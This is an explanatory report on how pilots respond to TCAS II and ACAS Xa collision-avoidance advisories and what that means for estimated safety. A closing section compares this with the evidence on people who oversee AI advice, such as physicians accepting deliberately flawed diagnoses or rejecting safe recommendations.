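When one pilot ignores the advice, the other can receive unsuitable instructions. In one simulated encounter, one aircraft was descending at about 2,300 feet per minute while the crew of the other ignored advisories to level off and then climb. In one run, TCAS II told the descending pilot to level off and climb, and the two aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. In another, small sensor errors led TCAS II to tell that pilot to maintain the descent and then increase it to 2,500 feet per minute. This hardly changed the descending aircraft's path, and the vertical distance between the two was 53 feet. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 13 of the 20 runs with TCAS II and in five with ACAS Xa.

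Across all the encounters, however, whether both pilots responded mattered more than which system they used. In encounters with both turns and changes of vertical speed, near mid-air collisions remained in 3.9 per 1,000 with TCAS II and 3.4 with ACAS Xa, the newer system, when both pilots responded. When only one pilot responded, the figures rose by about 29 and 36 per 1,000, to 33.3 and 39.8, so ACAS Xa left more near mid-air collisions than TCAS II.

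This ranking of the two systems may not hold in real traffic. The study drew the features of its encounters evenly from fixed ranges, with every closest approach at 12,000 feet, whereas real aircraft mostly fly straight. It cites a European validation study that used a more realistic mix of encounters and found ACAS Xa safer than TCAS II by 16% to 24% when pilots follow their advisories and by 47% when one of them does not. Even a 47% gain would not offset the effect of one pilot not responding, which increased the risk with TCAS II fivefold to twelvefold in all the encounters except those on straight paths. On straight paths, the risk rose from one event in a million runs to about one in 210.

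Sensor errors also mattered less than how pilots responded. With TCAS II, sensor errors raised the remaining risk by about 70% when aircraft changed vertical speed and by about 25% when aircraft also turned. With ACAS Xa, the increases were about 120% and 75%.

### Response depends on the situation

The mixing formula and these simulations apply the same R to every encounter. Real pilots are much more likely to follow some advisories than others. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, measured how much this variation changes the estimated risk.

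They used radar recordings of 80,955 American encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend. A pilot counted as having responded if the aircraft was moving in the advised direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds. This test is lenient, since the advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute. But it separated two distinct groups fairly well, since the pilots who passed reached a highest vertical speed that averaged close to 1,500 feet per minute.

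They then looked for the features of an encounter that best predict the response, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on one another, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables pointing directly to it. Software searched for the arrows that best represented the data. The researchers allowed arrows to run only forwards in time, from the geometry of the encounter to the advisory, then to the response and finally to the distance between the aircraft. They also let no more than five variables point directly to any other. The five that pointed to the pilot's response, from the strongest influence to the weakest, were:

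1. whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent
2. whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways
3. whether the advisory is to climb or to descend
4. the horizontal distance to the other aircraft
5. the aircraft's own vertical speed

The result is a lookup table that gives a response probability for each combination. Overall, pilots responded in 56% of encounters. They responded to only 29% of advisories that reversed their climb or descent, which implies about 71% for the rest. Some of the most common combinations show how wide the range is:

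| Situation | Share of encounters | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| "Climb" on a parallel approach, while descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, other aircraft within 1 nautical mile | 9.0% | 4% |
| "Climb" in nearly level flight, other aircraft within 1 mile | 4.6% | 39% |
| "Climb" in nearly level flight, 1 to 2 miles | 11.4% | 57% |
| "Climb" in nearly level flight, 2 to 3 miles | 7.1% | 70% |
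| "Descend" on a parallel approach, while descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, within 1 mile | 5.0% | More than 99.9% |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest response rates in the data. The lowest is understandable, because a pilot about to land would have to abandon the approach and can often see that the neighbouring aircraft is heading for its own runway. The highest is largely a product of the test. An aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute or more passes even if the pilot ignores the advisory, so this row is almost no evidence of whether pilots obeyed. The same problem raises the overall average somewhat.

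Outside parallel approaches, the lowest rate was 19%, for a "climb" advisory to an aircraft descending at 2,000 to 3,000 feet per minute with the other aircraft less than a mile away. That rate is based on only about 50 encounters. The three rows for nearly level flight are more reliable because they cover many more encounters and the aircraft usually could not pass the test by doing nothing. Londner and Moss suggest that pilots respond less at short distances because such advisories tend to come at low speed and low altitude, where pilots are more likely to see the other aircraft.

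The lookup table predicted individual responses better than any fixed probability could. Its root-mean-square error was 0.39, compared with about 0.50 for a model that always predicts 56%. The comparison used the same encounters that the table was built from, which favours the table.

### The same average, a higher risk

The radar recordings contain few encounters that would have ended in a near mid-air collision, so Londner and Moss used simulation to see how the variation affects the risk. They took 3,976,080 encounters from a model of American traffic. Dangerous encounters are much more common in this set than in real airspace, and each encounter has a weight that reflects how likely it is.

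The response table covers only encounters in which the first advisory requiring a change in vertical speed is a climb or descend advisory. After weighting, these make up about 20% of the simulated encounters but 88% of the near mid-air collisions that would occur without TCAS II. These figures support giving climb and descend advisories more weight than level-offs.

Londner and Moss calculated the risk ratio under three assumptions: pilots always respond, they respond in 66% of all encounters, or they respond with the probability given by the lookup table. The table's probabilities also average 66% over these encounters, so the last two calculations assume the same amount of non-response and differ only in which encounters it occurs. With the lookup table, the risk ratio was 21% higher when both aircraft had TCAS II and 11% higher when only one did.

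The difference follows from a short piece of algebra. For each encounter, let p be the probability that the pilot responds, and let b be the benefit of responding, meaning how much it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision. The risk averted is the average of p × b over all encounters, which is:

average(p × b) = average(p) × average(b) + covariance(p, b)

A model with one fixed response probability includes only the first term, so its error equals the covariance. The covariance is negative when pilots tend to respond less in the encounters where responding helps more, and the model then overstates the protection.

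An invented example shows how large the error can be:

| Type of encounter | Share | Benefit of responding | Response probability | Contribution to risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.006 |
| Dangerous | 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| All | 100% | 0.089 on average | 0.66 on average | 0.030 |

A model that uses only the averages gives a risk reduction of 0.66 × 0.089 = 0.059, almost twice the true reduction of 0.030. If the risk without the system were 0.10, the analyst would report a risk ratio of 0.41 when the real one was 0.70. Checking the average response rate would not reveal the mistake, because 66% is correct.

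The example also shows how an airline could improve its compliance rate without making its flights much safer. If training raises the response in mild encounters from 0.7 to 0.8, the average rises from 66% to 75%, but the extra risk averted is only 0.0009. If training instead raises the response in dangerous encounters from 0.3 to 0.4, the average rises only to 67%, but the extra risk averted is 0.008, about nine times as much.

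A similar effect probably arises between the pilots when both aircraft are equipped, which may help to explain why the increase was 21% with two equipped aircraft and 11% with one. Suppose that both pilots respond with probability 0.9 in half of all encounters and 0.42 in the other half, so that the average is again 66%. In a model that fixes the probability at 66%, both pilots fail to respond in 0.34 × 0.34 = 12% of encounters. The true figure is 17%, because the conditions that discourage one pilot also discourage the other. Clear weather could have this effect if each crew sees the other aircraft and decides that no manoeuvre is necessary.

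### How far to trust the 21%

In the simulations, response fell most clearly in the encounters with the highest benefit, where two aircraft typically flew head-on at the same level and would have come dangerously close without a manoeuvre. The response probabilities for these encounters came from real encounters that were similar on the five variables but often less dangerous. Some were parallel departures or similar procedures, where the pilots probably could see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advisory. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch. Pilots might respond more often in a real head-on conflict than the table predicts, in which case the 21% would be too high.

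The estimate is also uncertain because a significant number of the dangerous simulated encounters involved combinations with few or no radar recordings. Where there were none, the researchers used a response probability of 50%. The simulated pilots who did respond followed every advisory with the standard timing, so the estimate leaves out late and weak responses.

The 21% is therefore better evidence that the error can be large enough to matter than of its size. The sign of the covariance depends on these data, although the algebra does not. If pilots were good at recognising which advisories they could safely ignore, the covariance would be positive and a fixed probability would overstate the risk. Determining the sign would require knowing what the pilots could see, which neither the radar recordings nor the simulated encounters include.

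The same problem affects comparisons between systems. Suppose pilots tend to ignore one system's advice when it matters most but follow another's equally well in all encounters. A test with a fixed response probability would unfairly favour the first system, even if that probability were the correct average for both.

### When there is no advisory to follow

Some encounters produce no resolution advisory, sometimes because an aircraft has no working TCAS II or has it set to give only traffic advisories. About 2% of the airline flights that Michalski and Drozdowski sampled spent at least several minutes in one of these states.

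The remaining protection depends on the other aircraft's equipment. A crew with a working TCAS II can still receive a resolution advisory against an aircraft whose system is off or gives only traffic advisories, if that aircraft's transponder reports altitude. The outcome is then much the same as when one pilot never responds. If the other aircraft's transponder does not report altitude, the crew can receive only a traffic advisory.

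By design, TCAS II also gives no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet above the ground or climbing below 1,100 feet. This limit was relevant on 29 January 2025, when a regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), places the collision at about 278 feet above sea level.

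The jet's collision avoidance system worked as designed. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the board, reports that the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. The rules do not allow pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew could only look for the helicopter. It was night, they were turning to line up with a runway, and the helicopter was hard to pick out against the city lights. They noticed it about one second before the impact. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system.

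No assumption about how well pilots follow resolution advisories would have captured this risk, because the crew received none. An analyst who estimated protection using encounters at higher altitude and applied the result to the whole flight would have overstated protection on the final approach. The NTSB concluded that, without a resolution advisory, the crew were unaware of how severe the conflict was. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude the system stops giving resolution advisories, and only one knew. A pilot who does not know this limit could assume the danger has passed when no resolution advisory follows a traffic advisory.

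The collision had larger causes than the altitude limit. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the helicopter route, which ran close to the approach path, and the reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. It lists the limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

The altitude limit was a compromise to prevent unnecessary alerts. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts could be avoided, but the limit has stayed the same, and ACAS Xa currently has it too. In simulations of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II. When the investigators also lowered the limit to 300 feet, so that the jet's crew received resolution advisories, the risk of a near mid-air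 collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development, reduced the risk by more than 50% without any change to the jet.

The benefit of a lower limit would depend on crews abandoning a landing within seconds of an advisory. On parallel approaches, Londner and Moss found that pilots responded to only 7% of advisories that reversed their vertical direction, nearly all of which told a descending aircraft to climb. Many of those pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and did not need the advice, so a crew surprised by an unseen helicopter might respond more readily. A safety case that relied on advisories at 300 feet would need evidence of how pilots respond at that height, which neither the standard model nor an average from higher altitudes would provide.

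## Can the system be designed around how pilots respond?

In simulation, a collision avoidance system designed for a pilot whose response is uncertain prevents more near mid-air collisions than one designed for a pilot who always responds after 5 seconds. Having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre could help further, but nearly all of that gain depends on whether crews who now ignore advisories would leave the autopilot engaged. Airlines and regulators also train pilots and monitor how they respond, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much this has changed everyday flying.

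### Putting an uncertain pilot into the design

TCAS II calculates each advisory for a pilot who responds exactly as the standard pilot model assumes. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) proposed instead that engineers build statistical models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, and that a computer calculate the best advice from them. One motive was that TCAS II had become hard to modify, partly because it contained rules "whose justification has been lost".

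In 2011, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, added an uncertain pilot to this method. They describe an encounter with an unequipped aircraft as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- **States:** the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it.
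- **Actions:** no advisory, or an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which the system can later strengthen, reverse, weaken or end.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each state is to follow from the present one, given the action.
- **Costs:** 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.009 for strengthening it and 0.01 for reversing it.

With these costs, a first advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than about one percentage point.

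The computer starts from the moment when the aircraft come too close horizontally and works backwards, one second at a time. With k seconds left, the expected cost of taking action a in state s is:

J(k, s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(k − 1, s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the next state will be s′. The minimum means that the system will choose the lowest-cost action, a′, from then on. The results go into a table, and in flight the software looks up the current state and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The value of k is uncertain because the aircraft may turn or change speed, so the software averages over the possible values of k.

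P includes the pilot's response. In each second that a first advisory is showing, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1/6 probability of starting to respond. The average delay is 5 seconds, as in the standard model, but some pilots respond at once and others take much longer.

A rough calculation shows why this favours earlier warnings. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and only one pilot receives a "climb" advisory. To gain 100 feet with a standard climb, that pilot has to start at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft meet. The probability of starting in time is:

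| Warning before the aircraft meet | Pilot who always takes 5 seconds | Pilot who starts with probability 1/6 each second |
|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 100% | 67% |
| 15 seconds | 100% | 84% |
| 25 seconds | 100% | 97% |

By this measure, warnings longer than 11 seconds have no added benefit if the pilot responds after a fixed delay, but an 11-second warning fails a third of the time if the delay is uncertain.

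### When the advisory changes

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models of what a pilot does when a new advisory replaces the old one. In both, the pilot takes up the new advisory with probability 1/4 each second, after 3 seconds on average. The models differ in what happens until then:

- **Linear model:** the pilot stops following any advisory.
- **Quadratic model:** a pilot who was following the old advisory continues to follow it with probability 3/4.

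The linear and quadratic models are named for how the number of pilot states grows with the number of advisories. The linear model has 13 states and the quadratic model has 49.

This difference changes when the system reverses its advice. Suppose a pilot is following a "descend" advisory and it becomes safer to climb. Under the quadratic model, the pilot may keep descending for several seconds after the reversal, so the optimised system reverses in a wider range of situations to allow time for the change. Under the linear model, the pilot at least stops descending, so the system can wait longer.

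Strengthening an advisory shows the opposite pattern. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer plot a situation in which both aircraft are level and the pilot is following a "descend" advisory. The linear design never tells this pilot to descend faster, because its model gives any new instruction a 3/4 chance of making the pilot stop responding for the moment. Under the quadratic model, the pilot keeps descending in the meantime, so strengthening the advisory is sometimes worthwhile.

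### Estimating whether the pilot is responding

The software cannot observe directly whether a pilot has decided to follow an advisory. It keeps a probability for each pilot state and updates these every second using Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ probability of the observed vertical speed in that state × probability of reaching that state

If the aircraft begins to descend after a "descend" advisory, the software raises its estimate of the probability that the pilot is responding. It then weights the costs in its table by these probabilities before choosing the next action. TCAS II also checks for aircraft that move against their advisories, but engineers had to write a special rule for this.

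In one simulated encounter, the system issued a "descend" advisory because it had the lowest expected cost, at 0.044, compared with 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "climb". It strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The pilot began to respond three seconds after that, but the estimated probability of a response took another ten seconds to reach 95%. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. With TCAS II, which issued its first advisory six seconds later than the optimised system, the same encounter ended in a near mid-air collision.

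A single example cannot show which system is better, and Kochenderfer and colleagues had earlier published an encounter that TCAS II resolved and their prototype did not. The 2011 study therefore compared the systems in half a million simulated encounters, based on nine months of US radar data. It tested each system with three kinds of pilot, including one with fixed delays of 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 seconds for later ones. These are the near mid-air collisions per million encounters:

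| System | Fixed-delay pilot | Linear pilot | Quadratic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the fixed-delay pilot | 58 | 140 | 93 |
| Optimised for the linear pilot | 59 | 72 | 65 |
| Optimised for the quadratic pilot | 73 | 79 | 67 |
| TCAS II, version 7.1 | 113 | 269 | 206 |

The system optimised for a fixed delay did very well with the fixed-delay pilot, but its near mid-air collisions rose by 142% with the linear pilot and by 61% with the quadratic pilot. The system optimised for the linear pilot did almost as well with the fixed-delay pilot and had about half as many near mid-air collisions with the linear pilot.

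This robustness required few extra advisories. The two probabilistic designs issued advisories in about 13% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for the fixed-delay design and 47.5% for TCAS II. However, they strengthened their advisories three to five times as often as TCAS II, and strengthened advisories demand more of pilots late in an encounter.

The comparison with TCAS II is less conclusive than the one among the optimised designs. The simulations had no sensor errors, and the optimised systems were research prototypes that had not yet met the practical demands of pilots and controllers.

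### From the prototype to ACAS Xa

ACAS Xa, the version of the new family meant for airliners, also takes its advice from a table computed in this way. According to Katz and colleagues, the calculation still assumes that the pilot has a fixed probability of starting to respond in any given second. It models the other aircraft as accelerating at random, so it does not assume that aircraft's crew will cooperate.

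The designers also considered which advisories pilots dislike. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months of adjusting the system's penalties. Pilots find reversals surprising and often resist crossing advisories, so the designers tried to make both rare. The first three of nine versions issued fewer advisories than TCAS II overall, but more instructions to climb or descend. The team then raised the penalty for advisories that require a large change in vertical speed. The ninth version issued 28% fewer instructions to climb or descend than TCAS II, and fewer than half as many reversals and crossings.

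EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares a later version with TCAS II in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots followed their advisories, the remaining risk was 16% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II, or 24% lower if the other aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions, which ACAS Xa can use. When one of two pilots did not follow the advisories, the risk was about 47% lower with ACAS Xa. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

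TCAS II did better in a few respects. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, it left slightly less risk when both aircraft had a system and both pilots complied. It also gave advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. In all the encounters without advisories, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. When the other aircraft had no system, ACAS Xa more often failed to give a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before a resolution advisory (104 encounters, against 71 for TCAS II). Those pilots would have less time to prepare, but a simulation that assumes a fixed 5-second response would not show any effect.

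EUROCONTROL tested only the standard pilot model and one in which the pilot never responds, although a more realistic model was available. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) mentions a "typical" pilot model based on the broader range of responses observed in practice. The 47% figure is good evidence that ACAS Xa performs better when the other crew does nothing, but it does not cover a pilot who climbs at half the advised rate. Stroeve did not find the same advantage in simulations with a less realistic mix of encounters.

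ACAS Xa has passed its main technical hurdles but has not replaced TCAS II. Its developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then evaluated it for nine months on flights across the United States. Katz and colleagues report that the FAA has issued the technical standard that manufacturers need to build it, and they expect TCAS II to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. Europe had to change its rules to allow it. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed the change in *NPA 2023-04* (2023) and planned for the European Commission to adopt it in 2024. In its subsequent opinion, EASA proposed allowing aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. As of 2026, regulators are moving to allow ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II, but there is little public evidence of how airline pilots respond to it.

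### Errors in the response model

An optimised system is vulnerable to any error in the model it was optimised on. The 142% increase shows this for a fixed delay, but the probabilistic model also has errors. A constant probability of 1/6 gives delays with a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the delays recorded on board European airliners. The model therefore overstates how many pilots respond instantly or very late. It is mathematically convenient because the table only has to record whether the pilot has started responding, not how long the advisory has been showing.

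The model also assumes that nearly everyone responds eventually. Under the 1/6 rule, nearly half of the pilots who had not responded after 8 seconds would be responding visibly by 12 seconds. In the European radar data, only one of 41 such pilots had begun even a weak response to a climb or descend advisory by then. A pilot who has done nothing for 8 seconds is probably not going to follow the advisory, but the software does not account for this, because its model gives that pilot the same 1/6 chance of responding in the next second as at the start.

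The model's omission of weak responses is a less serious gap. It does not include pilots who climb too gently, but the table takes the aircraft's actual vertical speed into account, so the system can still react to a slow climb.

Pilots may also respond differently to a new system. If ACAS Xa gives far fewer unnecessary advisories, pilots may trust it more, and response rates measured with TCAS II would underestimate how often they respond to it. If pilots more often get a resolution advisory with little time to prepare, they may respond more slowly. Designing the system for pilots who respond unreliably can also make their responses less reliable, because it leads to earlier and more frequent advisories, including more unnecessary ones.

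Engineers reviewing such a system therefore have to examine the response model as closely as the software. Kochenderfer and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2010, when they noted that engineers might not be able to understand the optimised logic directly, so confidence would have to come from the methods that produced it.

### Letting the autopilot respond

According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus made the response automatic on its A380 and A350 jets partly because it was concerned that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. TCAS II sends the advisory to the autopilot, which flies the climb or descent, and to the flight director, the display that guides a pilot flying by hand. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot and take over.

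SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from 2011, simulated what would happen if all aircraft with TCAS II had this function. In the baseline, pilots flew by hand and 20% did not respond, which gave a risk ratio of 32.3%. The study then made two alternative assumptions about that 20%: either they all let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, or they all still refused. With an acceleration of 0.25 g, the risk ratios were:

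| Delay of the automatic response | Everyone lets the autopilot fly | Those who refused still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 seconds | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 seconds | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| 7 seconds | 22.9% | 38.6% |

With a 4-second delay, automation reduces the risk ratio by 19.8 percentage points if everyone accepts it, but by only 1.4 points if the same pilots still refuse. About 93% of the potential gain therefore depends on the assumption that they stop refusing. Flying the manoeuvre more precisely adds little. In the study, manual pilots with realistic variation in timing and strength had a risk ratio of 33.2%, barely worse than the 32.3% for the standard pilot.

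The true figure probably lies between the two columns. In the Dallas–Fort Worth simulator experiments, pilots usually left the autopilot engaged but tended to disconnect it when an advisory was confusing and conflicted with the controller. A reliable estimate would need in-service data on how many crews who would otherwise refuse an advisory leave the autopilot engaged.

Automation can also increase the risk. When the simulated autopilot took 5 seconds to respond to every advisory and the same pilots still refused advisories, the risk ratio was slightly worse than with manual flying. The standard pilot takes only 2.5 seconds to respond to a reversal or a strengthening, so the study recommended a delay of 4 seconds or less.

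SESAR Joint Undertaking also tested issuing advisories 3 seconds later than usual, with an autopilot that responded after only 2 seconds. This removed some unnecessary advisories for aircraft that were about to level off, and the risk ratio still fell by about 60%. But in one encounter, an aircraft received the later advisory to climb through the other's altitude just before the other began to climb too. They passed 50 feet apart, compared with 1,200 feet under the usual timing. Later advisories would also leave a crew that disconnected the autopilot less time to respond, so the system would depend more on crews accepting the automatic response.

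Another automatic function prevents some advisories by reducing an aircraft's vertical speed as it approaches its assigned altitude, early enough to avoid triggering TCAS II. This could be useful in Europe, where about 65% of first advisories are instructions to level off, and it does not require pilots to accept a sudden manoeuvre. It would not help aircraft that are actually on course to collide.

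These results all come from simulations. The European radar study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing crews, but only some Airbus aircraft have the automatic response. That comparison therefore does not show whether the automatic response works. To find out, researchers would have to compare aircraft with and without it and record when crews disconnect it.

### Training and monitoring pilots

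The clearest measured effect of training comes from the simulator study in which pilots complied with advisories more often after practising ones that conflicted with a controller's instructions. Only data from actual flights can show whether such an improvement lasts until a real advisory, which may come years later.

Ways to collect such data already exist. The FAA looks for problems by combining radar tracks with the advisory messages that aircraft broadcast. In Europe, a network of ground stations monitored upper airspace for more than three years. SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the network could deliver valid advisories within two seconds and filter out false ones. Airlines can also assess their own crews from recorded flight data, using the guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL.

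Katz and colleagues credit monitoring with showing how TCAS II alerts interact with the structure of the airspace, which helped the ACAS X designers reduce unwanted alerts. It is harder to show that feedback changes how pilots respond, because advisories are so rare. Suppose a training programme raised the share of climb and descend advisories that pilots follow from 31% to 41%. By a standard statistical calculation, analysts would need about 360 of these advisories from before the programme and 360 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Michalski and Drozdowski found 270 in a year of core European traffic, so even with data from that whole region, analysts would need about 16 months before the programme and 16 months after it.

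An airline that flies 500,000 hours a year in similar airspace would have about 16 climb or descend advisories annually, so it would need more than 20 years to collect 360. It can learn from individual cases, such as by discussing a late response with the crew, but it cannot tell from its own compliance rate whether its training works. To find that out, airlines would have to pool their data and score it by the same method.

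### When both pilots obey

All these measures are meant to make pilots follow the advice more closely, or to make the system work when they do not. Research on uncrewed aircraft shows that following the advice exactly can also cause problems.

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, gives a remote pilot two kinds of advice. A few minutes before a possible collision, it starts showing which headings and vertical speeds to avoid in order to stay well clear of the other aircraft. The pilot chooses a manoeuvre and may have to ask a controller for permission. If the danger persists, ACAS Xu issues resolution advisories, which can call for a turn as well as a climb or descent. Two ACAS Xu units coordinate their resolution advisories, but not the earlier guidance.

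Remote pilots have followed some of this advice well in simulators. In a 2020 experiment by Rorie and colleagues with an early version of ACAS Xu, they responded to resolution advisories after 2.8 seconds on average and complied with 94% of the vertical ones. Compliance with advisories to turn also began at 94% but fell below 50% from the fourth update onwards. The researchers attributed the drop to the large number of updates. Pilots took 17 seconds on average to act on the earlier guidance, including the time to consult a controller.

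Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, simulated pairs of uncrewed aircraft whose pilots followed the guidance strictly. In one encounter, one aircraft was climbing while the other descended on a course 45 degrees different. When the pilots took 14.5 seconds to respond to most updates, the aircraft turned and changed altitude a few times and then passed each other. When the pilots took only 4.5 seconds, the aircraft were still swerving and changing altitude when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed each other.

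Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which both sides keep acting but neither makes progress. Each pilot moves away from the other aircraft until the guidance allows a return to the original course. Both then turn back, which recreates the conflict, and the guidance directs them apart again. No single instruction is wrong, but the guidance doesn't include a way for both aircraft to get back on course without meeting again.

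Across 72 encounters, guidance or advisories were still active more than two minutes after the planned meeting in up to 17% of runs, depending on how the pilots responded. This never happened when pilots manoeuvred only vertically. Faster responses also made the aircraft less likely to come closer than the well-clear limits, so they were not worse in general. With sensor errors added, the aircraft in the example escaped the livelock in seven of ten runs, apparently because the errors disturbed the repeating pattern.

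The livelock did not lead to a near mid-air collision, and real pilots would probably not keep swerving for minutes. Stroeve and colleagues expect that controllers who can see the traffic, or remote pilots who make better decisions than the simulated ones, might break the pattern. The simulations left out right-of-way rules, but those would not have helped because they do not apply when one aircraft is climbing and the other is descending. Near mid-air collisions did occur in some other simulations where pilots followed the advice. With sensor errors, they occurred even when pilots responded quickly to both the guidance and the resolution advisories, but only by turning. None occurred when pilots followed both kinds of advice horizontally and vertically.

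These results are a particular concern for automatic responses, because an autopilot that follows the guidance strictly will not improvise as a pilot might. EUROCONTROL (2026) says collision avoidance for uncrewed aircraft is designed for higher levels of automation, including flights that lose the link to their remote pilot, and ACAS Xu is still going through European validation exercises. If a flight loses its link, nobody can step in to break a livelock, so the automatic system would need a safe way to return the aircraft to its route.

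## Do people who oversee AI respond in the same way?

Pilots have to follow a resolution advisory, which under the rules is presumed right, so the typical failure is to act too late, too weakly or not at all. A person who oversees an AI system usually has to judge whether its advice is right. Recent experiments and field data show that people both reject good advice and accept bad advice.

Pilot compliance rates provide almost no information about whether pilots accept bad advice. In radar studies, any departure from an advisory counts as non-compliance, so the crews who followed advisories about non-existent aircraft near Washington in March 2025 would have counted as compliant.

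Some kinds of AI oversight are closer to the pilot's task than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways human oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the system fails (handover), spot and correct its mistakes (error detection), or work with it to do better than either could alone (synergy). An engineer who has to shut down a system when a monitor raises an alarm is in nearly the same position as a pilot. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis, or a programmer who approves an AI's command, has to detect errors. Most of the recent evidence is about people in that position.

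### Accepting bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians perform when an AI's advice is sometimes wrong. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

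Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger. It would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

An earlier experiment with radiologists found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures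 were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these results may not apply to a real product, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice.

Intensive care physicians did much better in a simulation described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw what an AI system supposedly recommended, and then said whether they would stop the system from carrying out its recommendation automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if the figure includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's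 opinion.

Two features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could make physicians look more reliable than they are. Each physician had also settled on a dose before seeing the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own.

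The physicians do not seem to have investigated the unsafe recommendations much. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of them, showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanation or at the patient's chart or monitor. They probably recognised a bad dose because it was far from the one they had in mind. That works well against extreme errors, but it would also lead a physician to reject a recommendation that was unusual but right.

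### Rejecting good advice

The same physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Not all of these decisions were mistakes, because experts don't agree on the best dose in sepsis and the physicians' own doses for the same patient varied widely. Still, if only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped the same proportions, about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

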